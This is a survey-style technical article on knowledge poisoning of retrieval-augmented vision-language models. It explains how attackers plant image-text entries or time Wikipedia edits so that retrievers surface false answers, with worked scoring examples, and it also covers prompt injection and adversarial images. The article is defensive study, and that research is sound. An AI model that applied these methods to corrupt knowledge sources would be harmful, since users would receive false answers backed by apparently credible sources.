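# Robustness of retrieval-augmented vision-language models to poisoned knowledge sources

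## What does it mean to poison the sources of a model that looks up its answers, and who could do it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Some questions people ask it about photographs can be answered from the picture alone, such as how many windows a house has. Others require facts that a picture can't show, so many developers connect the model to a searchable store of articles and images, often copied from Wikipedia. The system finds the entries that best match the photograph or the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a VLM that uses it is a retrieval-augmented VLM.

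The store is also a weak point, because anyone who can write to it can influence the answers without changing the model or contacting the user. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds or alters entries so that the system answers wrongly.

### A church, a question and an encyclopedia

*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfoSeek, a dataset of questions about photographs. One example pairs a picture of Dominus Flevit Church in Jerusalem with the question "Who designed this building?" The answer, Antonio Barluzzi, does not appear in the picture.

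A VLM on its own has to answer from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. That may well be enough for questions about the Eiffel Tower, but it often isn't for questions about a small church. In *Encyclopedic VQA*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) suggested that detailed facts about obscure things appear too rarely on the web for a model to learn them properly. Their dataset, Encyclopedic-VQA, contains questions about particular species and landmarks. PaLI, a large Google VLM that then held the best score on an older benchmark of mostly common-sense questions, answered 13.0% correctly. A prototype that looked things up automatically reached 48.8%, and a system with perfect retrieval reached 87.0% on the questions that a single article can answer. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures have aged, but the gap between them explains why people build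 lookup systems.

The system searches a store called its knowledge base. Mensink and colleagues supply one that holds two million English Wikipedia articles with their images, with the text as it stood on 13 August 2022. Each item, usually an image paired with text, is called an entry. A component called the retriever compares the photograph of the church with the stored images and returns the k closest entries, known as the top-k. The generator, the model that writes the answer, then reads the question and those entries. If all goes well, the entries include the article on Dominus Flevit, and the generator finds Barluzzi's name there.

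Someone could add an entry whose picture looks like Dominus Flevit but whose text credits a different architect. If that entry reaches the top-k and the generator uses it, the user gets the wrong name with a source attached. Mensink and colleagues count attribution among the advantages of lookup because people can check where an answer came from, but anyone who checks this source will find the same wrong name there.

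### From text to pictures

The idea comes from systems that handle only text. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the knowledge base as a new place to attack a language model. Their attacker picks a question (who is the CEO of OpenAI?), picks a false target answer (Tim Cook), and plants a few texts in the base to bring that answer about. Write D for the clean knowledge base, Γ for the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k texts that the retriever returns for a question Q from the two together. For M target questions Q₁ to Q_M with target answers R₁ to R_M, the attacker wants the Γ that solves

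$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,E(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The quantity to the right of "max" is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the target answer.

Zou and colleagues found this problem too hard to solve directly, so they split it into two conditions that each planted text must meet. The retrieval condition requires the text to rank among the top-k for the question, and the generation condition requires the model to give the target answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. For example, a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but supply no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one per condition. They planted five texts per question in a base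 of 2,681,468 clean ones and, without access to the retriever, reached an ASR of 97% on questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries.

Text attacks do not work unchanged on a system that searches by photograph. *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for existing text attacks on such a system. The retriever ranks entries by how much their images resemble the user's picture, so a false text with no matching image never reaches the top-k results, however persuasive it is.

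Several groups overcame this obstacle in 2025, apparently in parallel. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) in *MM-PoisonRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *PoisonedEye*, and *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) all plant images and text together, as do Yu and colleagues. More than one of these papers describes its attack as the first of its kind. The attacks target more than one sort of system. Yu and colleagues assume a user who supplies a photograph, as in the church example, while Ha and colleagues assume a user who types a question and a system that searches for pictures to answer it.

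### Three attacks that resemble it

Poisoning the training data is the older threat. An attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, which changes the model's weights. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do to a model that a large company has trained and released. An entry planted in a knowledge source leaves the weights unchanged and affects an answer only when the retriever returns it, so deleting the entry should end its effect on later answers.

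Prompt injection is harder to separate from knowledge poisoning because both can arrive in a planted document. Prompt injection gives the model an instruction to follow, whereas knowledge poisoning gives it a false statement to accept as true. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, classifies planted documents by whether they serve as misleading evidence, carry an instruction, or act as a backdoor that stays inactive until a question contains a trigger phrase. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands is not designed to stop a plain sentence that names the wrong architect. However, the categories can overlap. One attack that Ha and colleagues classify as knowledge poisoning pairs its image with a caption that instructs the system to judge the entry relevant.

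An attacker can also tamper with the user's photograph and leave the knowledge base unchanged. In *HV-Attack*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) add noise to the picture that is too faint for a person to notice. The noise makes the retriever fetch irrelevant entries and the generator misread the picture. They tested the attack on 1,000 InfoSeek questions with a knowledge base of two million image-text pairs. With one of their retrievers, the share of questions for which any of the top five entries contained the answer fell from 43.26% to 2.31%. With two openly available VLMs as generators, exact-match accuracy fell from 20.41% to 3.28% for BLIP-2 and from 29.77% to 10.45% for LLaVA.

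Those losses are steep, but causing them takes unusual access. Luo and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the retriever and can give it one altered copy of the photograph and the generator another. Someone who only intercepts an upload controls a single picture. The attack also makes the system give wrong answers without letting the attacker choose them. Someone who poisons the knowledge base needs no contact with the user, can prepare months ahead, and can try to plant a particular falsehood that every later visitor to the church will receive.

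### How a false entry gets in

Most attack papers assume that the attacker can add a few entries to the knowledge base, and discuss this assumption in about a paragraph. Zou and colleagues list malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news and purpose-built websites as ways to poison a knowledge base collected from the internet, and insiders as a way to poison a company's private one. How plausible these routes are depends on how the operator fills the knowledge base.

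Knowledge sources that accept user contributions are the easiest to poison, because users are allowed to add entries. Ha and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that searches product listings. Without breaking into the system, a dishonest seller could use an existing account to upload a doctored product image or caption, leading the assistant to recommend the product on false grounds.

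The open web is nearly as exposed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied large image collections that their makers publish as lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images from those addresses themselves. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can choose which images its old addresses return. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each collection they priced, which is about 40,000 of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M. They looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

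The researchers studied training data, but a knowledge base built from such a list would have the same weakness. Someone who buys a domain can change the image but not the caption, which is in the published list, so the attacker has to put the whole falsehood into the picture. A fairly simple remedy is to add a cryptographic hash of each image, a kind of fingerprint, to the list so that the downloader can discard any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six collections did this after the researchers contacted them. However, harmless changes to an image also break the match. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

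### What the 6.5% estimate measured

Wikipedia matters most for Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, because both use it as their knowledge base. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, half of it within about five minutes by the count of Carlini and colleagues. But people who build datasets from Wikipedia generally work from periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a false edit is live when an article is copied, it stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site.

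When Carlini and colleagues did their study, the English Wikipedia produced a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular order at a steady pace, so an outsider could use the previous snapshot to estimate when the next would reach a given article. Most estimates were within about 30 minutes of the true times, which were themselves known only to within about 30 minutes. The researchers also measured how long bad edits last, using every edit to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, and found that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

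They combined the two measurements into an average over all articles D. In simplified notation,

$$A=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}(1-p_i)\,b_i$$

where p_i is the probability that editors undo the edit before the snapshot reaches article i, and b_i is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes too late. Editing earlier makes lateness less likely and reversion more likely. At the best compromise, A came to 0.065.

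Papers on knowledge poisoning often state that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia, a figure that comes from Carlini and colleagues. Zou and colleagues cite it in roughly that form and note that the analysis is conservative, while Yu and colleagues repeat it without the note. The wording is loose, since almost anyone can edit almost any article. The figure estimates how often a single well-timed edit would have survived into a snapshot, averaged over the encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, for ethical reasons, and worked entirely from past records.

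The estimate is conservative because it uses the least favourable snapshot time for the attacker within each interval and allows only one attempt per article, although a determined attacker could keep trying. But it also overstates the threat by ignoring bans and limits on the rate of editing, and by choosing the best timing with hindsight. Carlini and colleagues say those obstacles would probably keep a real attacker from poisoning as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The same method gave between 0.95% and 25.3% for other languages, with a median of 8.2%.

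The encyclopedia-wide average is the wrong number to use for the church. A knowledge poisoner targets one article, or a handful, so bans and rate limits hardly matter. The attack depends on how long a false sentence lasts on that particular page. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers might prefer less active articles. Those are plausibly the ones a VLM most needs to look up.

The 6.5% estimate concerns edits to existing articles, while many of the published attacks add a new entry, with its own image, next to the true one. The attack papers tend to pass over this further mismatch. Ha and colleagues explicitly rule out changes to existing entries, so their attacker cannot overwrite Barluzzi's name, as a Wikipedia vandal could, and leave no correct passage to compete with the false one. The estimate also does not cover getting a specially prepared image into the encyclopedia and keeping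 it there.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the problem before publication and suggested two fixes. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect 89.5% of them from a randomly placed malicious edit. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a while and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. In the paper's data, editors catch, within a day, about 90% of the edits they eventually revert.

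### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Attack papers differ most in two assumptions, and their success rates are hard to interpret without knowing them. One is how many questions the attacker wants to affect. The narrowest attacker wants one false answer to one question. A single question is hard to define when it includes a photograph, because every visitor to Dominus Flevit takes a different picture and the attacker sees none of them in advance. Yu and colleagues therefore target a class of images. They collect pictures similar to those a user might submit and fit the planted entries to their common features. In their example, the images show a protected animal, the question is whether one may hunt and eat it, and the attacker's false answer is yes. Zhang and colleagues likewise extend their single planted entry from one query to a class of queries. The broadest attacker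 wants to spoil the answers to all questions, which is closer to sabotage than to deception, and usually does so by planting something irrelevant that the retriever ranks first every time.

The other assumption is how much the attacker knows about the system. A black-box attacker cannot see inside it, while a white-box attacker has the weights of one or more components. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Under the definition Tran and colleagues use, the attacker can still send queries and see the responses, but the black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever or the language model. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an even weaker attacker, who publishes one altered image per question, controls no text, and has no access to the system. This is close to the position of somebody who has bought an expired domain.

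| Attack | Aim | Access to the system | Planted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (text only) | One question, chosen answer | None, or the retriever | Five texts per question |
| Ha and colleagues, local attack | One question, chosen answer | None, or the retriever | One image-text pair per question |
| Yu and colleagues | A class of images, chosen answers | Retriever and reranker (a component that reorders the results) | Five image-text pairs per question |
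| Liang and colleagues | One question, chosen answer | None | One image per question |
| Ha and colleagues, global attack | All questions, useless answers | The retriever, or the whole system | Five pairs in total, or one |

What attackers need to know about a system depends on their aim. A false entry about one church can succeed because its subject matches the question, but an entry meant to come first for every question can't rely on its subject, so the attacker must exploit how the retriever measures similarity. Ha and colleagues define no version of their global attack for an attacker without access. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) tests such an attack on systems that retrieve document pages as images and finds them robust to it, although attacks on chosen questions work. Tran and colleagues list a black-box attack on questions in general, but for text-only systems.

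An attacker could realistically add a few entries to an open knowledge store, and the number required has been falling. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits its attacker to one text per question, on the grounds that this is easier to carry out and harder to notice. Knowing the retriever is also fairly realistic, since many developers use a public one. Zou and colleagues cite ChatRTX, an Nvidia product whose default retriever anyone can download. They also assume that the attacker can't see the knowledge base, which makes their attacker weaker than a real one when the source is public, as Wikipedia is. Full access to the retriever, reranker and generator is much less realistic unless the system is made entirely of open components. The global attack of Ha and colleagues also fits its planted image to the same questions used to test it, which a real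 attacker could only guess.

Researchers test strong attackers anyway, and Zou and colleagues give the standard reason, Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Designs leak, so a defence that works only while the attacker does not know the retriever is unreliable. Secrecy also protects a system less than one might expect. Ha and colleagues found that entries they had fitted to one retriever still worked on others they had not used. Liang and colleagues, whose attacker knows nothing about the system, obtained the target answer for between 40.16% and 65.40% of the attacked questions in knowledge bases of 30,000 images. That range counts only images that had passed their own check for supporting the false answer, and the rest of each knowledge base consisted of general photographs, which were probably easy to outrank.

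## How does the system get from a photograph to an answer in an encyclopedia?

A planted entry has to get through every step between the photograph and the answer, so the steps determine what an attacker must imitate. The usual reference design is *EchoSight* (Yan and Xie, 2024). It searches for articles using only the picture, uses the question to choose a passage from them, and gives that passage to a language model. Yu and colleagues later attacked a pipeline with the same parts.

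### The picture search

The search starts with the photograph and does not use the question. An image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Yan and Xie use EVA-CLIP-8B, a large public encoder, without further training, to encode both the photograph and every image in the knowledge base.

The retriever then measures how close the photograph is to each stored image by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If v_q is the embedding of the user's photograph and v_i that of the i-th of n stored images, the score is

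$$s_i=\frac{v_q\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert},\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The retriever keeps the k best images,

$$\mathrm{Top}_k(q)=\{\,i : s_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } s_1,\dots,s_n\,\}$$

and fetches the articles they belong to. For their main results Yan and Xie keep 20 candidates, out of two million articles for Encyclopedic-VQA and 100,000 for InfoSeek. They filtered the smaller base out of the larger one themselves, because the makers of InfoSeek had not released theirs.

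The right article is often missing from the shortlist. It was among the 20 candidates for 77.9% of InfoSeek questions but only 48.8% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. For the other half of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, a planted entry on the shortlist would presumably appear without a correct article about the same subject.

### Choosing a passage and writing the answer

The question comes in at the next step. The reranker splits each candidate article into sections, puts the article's title at the head of each one, and scores every section against the photograph and the question together. A network called a Q-Former turns the photograph and question into 32 embeddings z₁ to z₃₂, and a text encoder turns the section into a single embedding t. The section's score is its best match with any of the 32, and the system averages that with the image similarity from the first search:

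$$S_r=\max_{1\le j\le 32}\mathrm{sim}(z_j,t),\qquad S=\alpha S_v+(1-\alpha)S_r,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Here S_v is the similarity of the best-matching image in the section's article, so all sections of an article have the same S_v. Adding one well-matched picture to an existing article would therefore seem to raise the scores of all its sections.

Reranking raised the share of questions with the right article in first place from 13.3% to 36.5% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 45.6% to 53.2% on InfoSeek. But it only reorders the shortlist, so it can't recover an article that the picture search missed. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right article. With 500 candidates, the right article was among the first 20 after reranking for 70.3% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions, but retrieval took about 21.6 seconds per question instead of 1.2.

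Yan and Xie trained the reranker largely on near misses, articles with pictures that resemble the photograph but a different subject. It therefore learned to reject an article about a similar-looking church if the text is irrelevant. A planted entry has a matching picture and relevant text, and the training does not penalise false statements.

The generator is an ordinary text-only language model that receives the top-ranked section and the question, but not the photograph. When Yan and Xie gave it the correct section, the model they used for Encyclopedic-VQA answered 89.9% of the questions correctly. With the system's own search, it scored 41.8%. Without the reranker, the model read the article that the picture search ranked first and scored 19.4%, slightly below the 21.0% it scored from the question alone. Most of the errors therefore come from the search. Because the generator can't see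 the photograph, any check that the passage matches it has to happen before the generator receives the passage.

### Three entries with invented scores

In a simplified version of the question about who designed Dominus Flevit, each embedding has two numbers instead of many hundreds. The user's photograph has the embedding (3, 4) and the real article's image has (4, 3), so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. The knowledge base also holds an article on another church and a planted entry that names the wrong architect. The retriever keeps two entries.

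| Entry | Image embedding | Image similarity | Best section's score S_r | Combined score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted entry, wrong architect | (8, 15) | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Real article on Dominus Flevit | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.830 |
| Article on another church | (12, 5) | 0.86 | not scored | – |

The system discards the other church after the picture search. The planted section then scores slightly higher than the real one, so the generator receives only the planted section, because it is given only the top-scoring one.

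The planted entry works only if both its picture and its text fit the query. If its text were about opening hours and scored 0.30, its combined score would fall to 0.645 and the real article would win. If it kept its text but carried an unrelated picture with a similarity of 0.20, it would not reach the reranker, so its text score of 0.72 would not matter. When Yu and colleagues planted pictures alone, the retriever returned them, but without text related to the question they did not produce the target answer. Planting the pictures and the texts as separate entries also failed.

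### Searching with the picture and the words at once

Other retrievers use the question from the start. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniIR*, trained a single retriever on ten datasets, InfoSeek among them, that accepts a picture, a text or both as its query. Their best version builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders whose training places a picture and its caption close together, so that the system can compare pictures directly with words. It embeds the photograph and question separately, adds them into one embedding, and does the same with each entry's image and text. Write f_I for the image encoder, f_T for the text encoder, q_i and q_t for the query's image and text, and c_i and c_t for the entry's. The similarity of query and entry then has four parts:

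$$\begin{aligned}s(q,c)={}&w_1w_3\,f_I(q_i)\cdot f_I(c_i)+w_2w_4\,f_T(q_t)\cdot f_T(c_t)\\&+w_1w_4\,f_I(q_i)\cdot f_T(c_t)+w_2w_3\,f_T(q_t)\cdot f_I(c_i)\end{aligned}$$

The system learns the weights w₁ to w₄ in training. This example sets them all equal, so the score is the plain average of the four similarities. The numbers are again invented.

| Entry | Photo and image | Question and text | Photo and text | Question and image | Average |
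|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted image and text | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Real article | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Another church | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Planted image, irrelevant text | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Planted text, unrelated image | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The planted image with irrelevant text ranks below a different church here, whereas EchoSight's picture search would have ranked it first. To get an entry retrieved, the outsider has to imitate both a picture and a text, which requires guessing roughly what people will ask as well as what they will photograph.

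This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because an entry aimed at EchoSight also needs text that suits the reranker. A fused score is a sum, so very good text can make up for a mediocre image match, to an extent that depends on the learned weights. This is not possible in EchoSight, because its picture search removes every entry whose image matches too weakly, whatever its text.

Wei and colleagues also tried a version that combines image and text inside the network to produce one embedding, so there are no separate terms to satisfy. With CLIP, this version returned the right InfoSeek pair among the first five results for 36.8% of questions, compared with 44.6% for the weighted sum.

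A planted picture hardly matters when the system compares the photograph with text instead of stored images. *ReAG* (Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues, 2025) compares it with article titles and summaries for InfoSeek, but with stored images for Encyclopedic-VQA. The best choice seems to depend on the dataset. *Wiki-R1* (Ning, Qiu and He, 2026) lists results for an earlier system, ReflectiVA, which scored 40.1% on InfoSeek when it searched text and 28.3% when it searched images. On Encyclopedic-VQA, it scored 29.2% with text and 35.5% with images.

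When a system searches text with a photograph, an attacker should be able to get a false article retrieved by giving it the right title and a plausible summary, without adding a picture of the church. Yu and colleagues found a 0% success rate for text attacks on image-to-image search, but that result probably doesn't carry over to every system that starts from a photograph.

### Changes to the query

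EchoSight runs the same steps for every question. Systems from late 2025 and 2026 change the query, the shortlist or how the generator uses the retrieved content. Their developers report results for ordinary retrieval errors, so the claims below about planted entries are inferences from the designs.

The user's question is often useless as a search query. "What is the street address of this facility?" fits thousands of articles. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSeeker*, have a VLM look at the photograph and rewrite the question so that it names the subject, for example the Roue de Paris, a Ferris wheel. They train this rewriter by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever output earns a reward, and the reward here is higher the nearer the right article comes to the top. The system joins the photograph's embedding and the rewritten question's embedding end to end and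 compares them with entries joined in the same way. If all the embeddings have length one, the ranking follows

$$\alpha\cos(\text{photo},\text{image})+(1-\alpha)\cos(\text{question},\text{section})$$

with α = 0.59 for Encyclopedic-VQA and 0.63 for InfoSeek. Rewriting raised the share of questions with the right article in first place from 28.0% to 44.1% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 53.5% to 67.0% on InfoSeek.

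Naming the subject in the query helps retrieve the true article, but it helps retrieve a false one with the same name just as well. It may even help the attacker, who can't predict the user's photograph or wording but can be fairly sure that the rewritten query will contain "Dominus Flevit". Naming the subject should hinder attacks that depend on a specially prepared picture with unrelated text.

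In *Learning to Search*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made InfoSeek, let the model decide whether to search. At each step, their agent can answer, search by image, search by text, or caption the photograph to help form a query. An image search returns one article, and a text search returns three sections. They trained the agent on recorded sequences of these decisions, sorted by difficulty.

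The agent answered 5.4% of test questions without searching, and a poisoned knowledge base cannot affect those answers. For another 53.2%, it used only text searches. A false text needs no matching picture to be found this way, provided that the model has recognised the subject and searches for it by name. When the agent searches by image, the planted picture has to rank first rather than among the first 20. This is harder to achieve, but if it succeeds, the false entry is the only one returned. The agent searched again for about a third of the questions, which gives both the true article and the false one another chance to be retrieved.

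The agent seldom answers correctly when its search misses the right article. Chen and colleagues found that 88.6% of its answers were wrong in those cases, compared with 29.6% when it had retrieved the right article.

### Changes to the shortlist

Long shortlists contain a lot of irrelevant text. When Compagnoni and colleagues gave a small VLM every passage from the top 20 articles, its accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 18.3% with no lookup to 10.1%. They then added a critic, another small VLM that reads the photograph, the question and one passage at a time and judges whether the passage helps answer the question. With the critic, accuracy rose to 27.0% on InfoSeek and from 19.2% to 38.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA.

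The critic judges relevance. A passage that names the wrong architect for Dominus Flevit is still relevant to the question of who designed it, so the critic would probably accept it. The critic is more likely to stop attacks that fill the shortlist with irrelevant passages, because it was trained to reject them.

Their system also searches twice, first with the whole photograph and then with a crop around the subject of the question, and merges the results. The crop removes distracting background, but a planted image can now match either of two queries instead of just one.

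Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, deal with repetition. Their system uses CLIP to fetch 64 text passages and keeps five. It takes the most relevant passage first, and then repeatedly adds the passage t with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(t)-(1-\lambda)\max_{u\in P}\mathrm{sim}(t,u),\qquad \lambda=0.6$$

where rel(t) is the passage's relevance to the query and P is the set already chosen. The subtracted term penalises a passage that closely resembles one already in the set.

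The similarity penalty ought to weaken an attacker who plants five near-copies of one false text, since after the first copy the others lose most of their value. But it also lowers the value of a true passage that resembles a false one already chosen. Suppose the attacker copies the true passage, changes only the architect's name, and the altered copy ranks first. If the true passage then has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the false one, its value is 0.6×0.8 − 0.4×0.9 = 0.12. A passage on another subject, with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, gets 0.22 and takes the next place. A rule meant to add variety can thus push out the passage that would have contradicted the false one. How often this happens would depend on what else is among the 64.

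### Changes to the way the generator reads

Compagnoni and colleagues also train their generator to write out its reasoning before it answers. They first use examples of reasoning that say whether a passage helps, then reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the required format. If both the true and the false passage about the church pass the critic, this reasoning might reveal that they name different architects. That would not establish which name is right, and the generator's training contrasts relevant passages with irrelevant ones.

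Ning and colleagues train the generator to cope with bad search results by making the results gradually worse. At the easiest level, the generator reads only the correct passage. The middle levels add a growing number of other passages, and at the hardest level the correct passage may be missing. The generator moves up a level once it answers more than 55% of recent questions correctly. They introduced this schedule because more than 80% of the training questions gave no learning signal under ordinary reinforcement learning. For most of those questions, the generator's answers were too rarely right.

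Training with distractors might help a generator ignore a planted entry that is off the subject, but it could help less, or even do harm, when the entry is on the subject. The distractors come from ordinary search errors, so they are usually about something else, and a model can learn to succeed by picking the passage that best fits the photograph and question. That habit could lead it to pick a careful attacker's entry, which is written to fit both.

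Zhu and colleagues place a VLM called the Inspector between the shortlist and the generator. It receives the photograph, the question and the retrieved text, and checks whether the text fits the picture and contains an answer. If the text passes, a text-only model writes the answer from it. If not, the Inspector answers from its parametric knowledge. They split the work because text-only models were better at finding answers in good text. When every section was correct, a text-only model from the Qwen family answered 93.45% of questions correctly, compared with 88.46% for a Qwen VLM that also had the photograph. When every section was wrong, the VLM did better, with 22.75% against 19.77%. The photograph therefore helped a little when the text was bad, which is the situation poisoning creates.

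The Inspector made the right choice for 82.1% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. It passed about 9% of the contexts it should have rejected, but that figure is for accidental errors, many of which describe the wrong subject. A planted entry that describes the right church but names the wrong architect passes both of the Inspector's tests, and the text then goes to a model that doesn't receive the photograph. The Inspector could detect the false name only if it already had the correct one, which would make the lookup largely unnecessary.

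Gao and colleagues' system runs its check after it answers. The VLM first scores each of the five passages for relevance, for concrete detail such as names and dates, and for agreement with the photograph. The generator answers from the best three. The system then estimates its confidence from how well those passages support the answer, how far they agree with one another and with the photograph, and how specific the answer is. It may swap passages and try again up to three times, but it accepts a new answer only if the estimated confidence rises.

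This confidence is a weak guide to correctness even without an attacker. On InfoSeek, answers with an estimate of 0.90 or more were correct 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.1% for answers below 0.70. A false passage that gives a name and a date gets the highest score for detail. If a true passage appears beside it, their disagreement should lower the confidence and prompt another attempt. But dropping either passage removes the disagreement, so the rule would accept the new attempt even if it dropped the true one.

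## How are answers scored with clean sources and with poisoned ones?

Researchers measure an attack by scoring a system's answers to the same questions before and after planting false entries in its knowledge base. For systems that start from a photograph, the questions usually come from Encyclopedic-VQA or InfoSeek. These datasets have different scoring rules, so a ten-point drop on one isn't equivalent to a ten-point drop on the other.

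### The questions

Mensink and colleagues built Encyclopedic-VQA from two existing photograph collections. It has about 221,000 question-answer pairs on 16,700 subjects. Each pair comes with up to five photographs, which gives about a million combinations of image, question and answer. The questions refer to "this church" or "this reptile" without naming the subject, so the system has to recognise it. For example, one question asks what "this church" was fitted with in 1914 (electricity).

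That question is single-hop because one article is enough to answer it. A two-hop question needs two articles in sequence. For example, one asks for the population of an animal's main competitor for food. The system has to identify the competitor, the spotted hyena, and then look up its population (between 27,000 and 47,000). An attacker could presumably spoil this answer by falsifying either article. Multi-answer questions, such as which fish live in a lake, call for a list.

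The test set has 5,750 questions: 3,750 single-hop questions with one answer, 1,000 two-hop questions and 1,000 multi-answer questions. Papers often report one score for single-hop questions and another for all questions, but they differ on which questions count as single-hop. Mensink and colleagues score multi-answer questions separately. Compagnoni and colleagues count about 4,800 single-hop questions, which matches the test set only if they include the multi-answer ones.

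InfoSeek is larger and more uniform. Chen and colleagues had annotators write question templates for 300 kinds of fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The researchers used these templates to generate about 1.35 million combinations of image, question and answer on some 11,000 subjects. Annotators also wrote 8,900 questions by hand. For one InfoSeek question about Dominus Flevit, the correct answer is the year the building was constructed, 1955.

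Chen and colleagues divided the evaluation questions into two splits to prevent systems from scoring well by memorising the training questions. The unseen-entity split covers subjects that never appear in training, while the unseen-question split covers familiar subjects but asks about facts that the training questions left out. The splits also matter for poisoning, because a system that had memorised the answers might ignore a false entry without being any better at judging sources.

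Encyclopedic-VQA comes with its own knowledge base, but teams that use InfoSeek have worked with several. InfoSeek's makers describe a base of 100,000 articles. Compagnoni and colleagues describe one of about six million entries, which they cut to 100,000 pages as earlier teams had done. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering*, found the original unavailable and rebuilt it from a copy of Wikipedia. Their main tests used only 1,700 entries, all relevant to the questions. When they added irrelevant entries to reach 100,000 and then two million, the search found the right entry less often.

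The size of the knowledge base can affect scores more than the choice of system. In *Learning to Search*, Chen and colleagues' agent scored 63.3% on InfoSeek with 10,000 entries and 48.7% with 100,000. A planted entry also competes with fewer others in a small knowledge base, so reports should give the size of the knowledge base with both clean scores and attack results.

### Marking Encyclopedic-VQA

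A rule requiring identical wording would reject "electric power" when the dataset's answer is "electricity", so Encyclopedic-VQA uses BERT matching (BEM), a small language model that predicts whether two answers to a question are equivalent. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained it on human judgments of answers to reading-comprehension questions. The raters decided whether a new answer could replace the reference answer without losing important information or adding anything misleading.

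BEM takes the question, the reference answer and the system's answer as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Mensink and colleagues count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.5. The retrieved entries aren't part of the input, so the score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a true entry, a false one or the model's own memory.

Counting shared words would be a poor way to score answers. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a reference answer "NP is not equal to co-NP" and a system that answers "P is not equal to NP". A standard word-overlap measure gives the system's answer 0.84 out of 1, even though it makes a different claim. This weakness would be a particular problem under attack, because a convincing false answer often resembles the true one.

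BEM agreed with human raters on 89.7% of test cases in which the answer did not match a reference word for word. Mensink and colleagues found 96% agreement on a sample of answers to their own questions, compared with 68% for exact matching. BEM was too strict in 3% of cases and too lenient in 1%. Those answers came from people, however, and Bulian and colleagues noticed a weakness with models that write freely. BEM generally accepts an answer that adds a more specific detail, such as a middle name or an exact date, even if the detail is unsupported. A poisoned entry that keeps the main fact and adds a false detail could therefore change the answer without lowering the score.

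Multi-answer questions have a looser rule. If G is the set of correct items and P the set the system gives, the answer is correct when

$$\frac{|G\cap P|}{|G\cup P|}\ge 0.5$$

and BEM compares the lists as text if they fail this test. Suppose a lake contains trout, perch and pike, and a false entry leads the system to answer trout, perch and salmon. The lists share two items out of four different ones, which gives exactly 0.5. The system gets full marks for an answer that includes the attacker's fish.

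### Marking InfoSeek

InfoSeek's scoring rule depends on the type of answer. Text answers, such as names, must exactly match one of the accepted wordings, so "USA" and "United States of America" both count. The generated part of the dataset has an average of 4.5 accepted wordings per question. Papers call this score VQA accuracy, after an older rule for datasets with ten human answers per question, which required three matches for full marks.

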